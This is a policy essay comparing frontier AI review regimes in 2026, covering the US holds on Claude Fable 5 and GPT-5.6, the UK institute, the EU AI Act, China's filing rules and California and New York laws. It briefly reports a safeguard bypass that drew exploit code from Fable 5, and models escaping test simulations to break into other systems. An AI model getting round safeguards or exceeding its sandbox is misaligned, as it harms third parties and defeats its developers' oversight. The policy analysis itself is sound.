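### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added a second kind of review. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary scheme for reviewing such models.

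Under the scheme, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates.

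On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. Wang (2026) added in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the metrics and starting date were also secret. The next day officials discussed the document with more than ten companies. According to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, only those companies were to learn the details, and people at the meeting were still debating whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September.

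Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the deadlines, the possible outcomes or the way a company can contest a result. Drug companies know all three in advance, even though they don't see the FDA's internal discussions of their applications.

The framework also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models. Its threshold depends on cyber ability, so a model that was exceptionally good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The framework does not cover open-weight models either. Officials told the companies that they would not ask for voluntary tests of these models for now (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

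A check before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. However, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models increase competition and help defenders, and a review that applied only to American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones.

The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary lead the review together, so a company with a complaint may not know which of them to contact.

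### The holds of June and July 2026

Officials had already intervened twice before the framework was ready.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after release | Asked OpenAI in June to limit the launch |
| Legal authority | Export-control law | None; it was a request |
| Effect | Anthropic withdrew both models from all users | About 20 cleared companies got access |
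| End | Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Public launch on 9 July |
| Length | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

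Export-control law can apply to people inside the United States because letting a foreign national use controlled technology there can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that the rule could apply to companies whose foreign staff used the models indirectly, for instance through an internal tool. The law also fits AI safety badly because its restrictions depend on nationality, which doesn't determine how dangerous a criminal is.

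Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic complied but disagreed that a narrow way around its safeguards was reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

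The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

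An unnamed senior official gave a different account, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and saying it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation includes a technical standard that another developer could try to meet.

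Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If that is right, the government's specialists did not think the original safeguards were weak. But the only public account of their view comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards they were testing.

The GPT-5.6 case came closer to a pre-release hold. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI first released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

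Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed the names and officials responded. OpenAI said the model had not reached the "Critical" level in its own policy. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the default because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

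CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before the wider launch. The delay may therefore have made the model safer, but nobody has published what changed or what the extra tests found.

### Whether the review was an informal licence

The White House denies that it ran a licensing system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Dean Ball, who had advised the administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor" licensing regime built from older legal powers.

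The official was right about the law in OpenAI's case, since no statute stopped the company from ignoring the request and releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models within hours, without giving detailed reasons. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. She called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance".

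For those few weeks, the voluntary review worked much like a licence. Officials decided which customers could have the model and when the restrictions would end. But the companies had none of the protections that normally come with a licence, such as published criteria and a right to appeal. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what criteria it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

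Whether the system lasted is less clear. ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly" preventing releases on unspecified criteria, but only these two cases are documented, and they were just weeks apart. The order against Anthropic also recalled models already on sale rather than blocking their launch. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, which it could not have done if officials had held each one for 30 days in turn. Officials may have reviewed several at once or let some through without review, but the public can't tell which because the framework is secret.

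### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain created its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and has no legal power over developers, so it can't demand access to a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but the institute has operated without them.

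It has done so by being useful to developers. Its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's, so it can build test networks that companies would struggle to build themselves. Developers have given it models with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

The institute used to have less access to models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not yet let it test their models before release, despite promising to at a summit five months earlier. Developers could become reluctant again if the institute's findings began to hurt their sales.

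Another limit of review is that skilled reviewers can make a serious failure less likely but can't promise that nobody will find a small one. Before Fable 5 launched, the British institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours looking for ways round its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But within three days of release, the US government had acted on the narrower bypass that Amazon's researchers had found.

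The institute publishes far more than CAISI does, including what its tests cost and the mistakes it made in setting them up. Other specialists can therefore check its work, and a company that ignored a warning would risk public embarrassment. The institute is probably the best example of an expert public assessor, but it isn't a regulator.

### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates frontier models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group, and the European Commission can add others. Most American proposals set the threshold ten times higher.

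A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. None of them requires the developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber-offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They normally send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, and often have to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the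 law.

Under the code, the developer makes the hardest judgement, which is how much risk is acceptable, and justifies its choice. Unlike California's officials, the Commission can reject the justification and take action.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

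The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be $1.95 billion for a company with a turnover of $65 billion. A penalty of $1 million a day, the minimum in the US Senate's AI Risk Evaluation Act, would take more than five years to reach that total. But the EU calculates the fine on the previous year's turnover, which can be much lower than current turnover if a company is growing quickly.

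The break-ins during security tests in 2026 gave the Commission its first obvious occasion to use these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing the incidents in July. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The US government had acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, though the public evidence was much weaker.

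Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant to keep their models in a simulation, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered every test. Whether the exemption applies may also depend on whether each model was already on sale in the EU when the test went wrong. If the lawyers are right, a European regulator could punish careless sales but would have no power to punish the careless testing that caused most of the known break-ins.

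Companies are trying to shape the EU's rules. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to address cybersecurity risks. They argue this would avoid a "race to the bottom". The Commission needs their technical knowledge, but if the companies write a standard, the Commission would have less reason to reject a justification based on that standard.

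### China's filing system

China comes closest to licensing, although it calls the process a filing. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), and the national office also reviews the application. The regulator had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025.

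A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out the tests. The company or a firm it hires does most of the work:

- it checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable;
- it draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable;
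- it asks questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them;
- it also asks harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

Unlike the White House framework, the standard publishes its pass marks. The last test is sensible because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. The measures set no public deadline for the review, and Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to allow several months.

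But the tests are mainly about content. The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. None of these risks concerns how well a model can hack, how much it would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it might escape control. The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, but one complete set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster.

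China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a government-backed standards committee issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance rather than law. The filing rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

The Cyberspace Administration doesn't depend on the companies for money or access, and a company can't lawfully launch without its approval. It is not independent of politics and was never meant to be. China has shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but the same method may not work for biological misuse or loss of control, because testing for those risks takes much longer.

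### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When it releases a new model above that compute threshold, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

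SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promise legally binding, but the company can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can't order the company to adopt a stronger framework or postpone a launch. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its list of causes includes help with biological weapons and escape from a developer's control. It includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person planned and directed using a model might fall outside the definition.

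A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger to life. But most kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or hurt, or a catastrophic risk materializes. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers by mistake, without deception or injury. Several of the 2026 break-ins seem to have been of this kind.

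In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which examines how California should carry out the law. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own precautions and produces evidence that the state can check. They argue that AI changes so quickly that strict rules could soon be wrong, while waiting could leave the public exposed. But they conclude that California still needs better ways to evaluate companies' claims, fuller reports of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates its own development.

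The report's writers know the subject well, and some now work for organisations with a stake in it. One has since joined California's emergency office and another Anthropic. An adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's first decisions, and that choice has already become more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still needs a framework, but California doesn't require a release report for a model below it. The EU's lower threshold would cover any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

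New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's SB 53. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's first version would also have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, so New York, like California, will be able to punish a company for hiding a danger but not for releasing a dangerous model it has described honestly.
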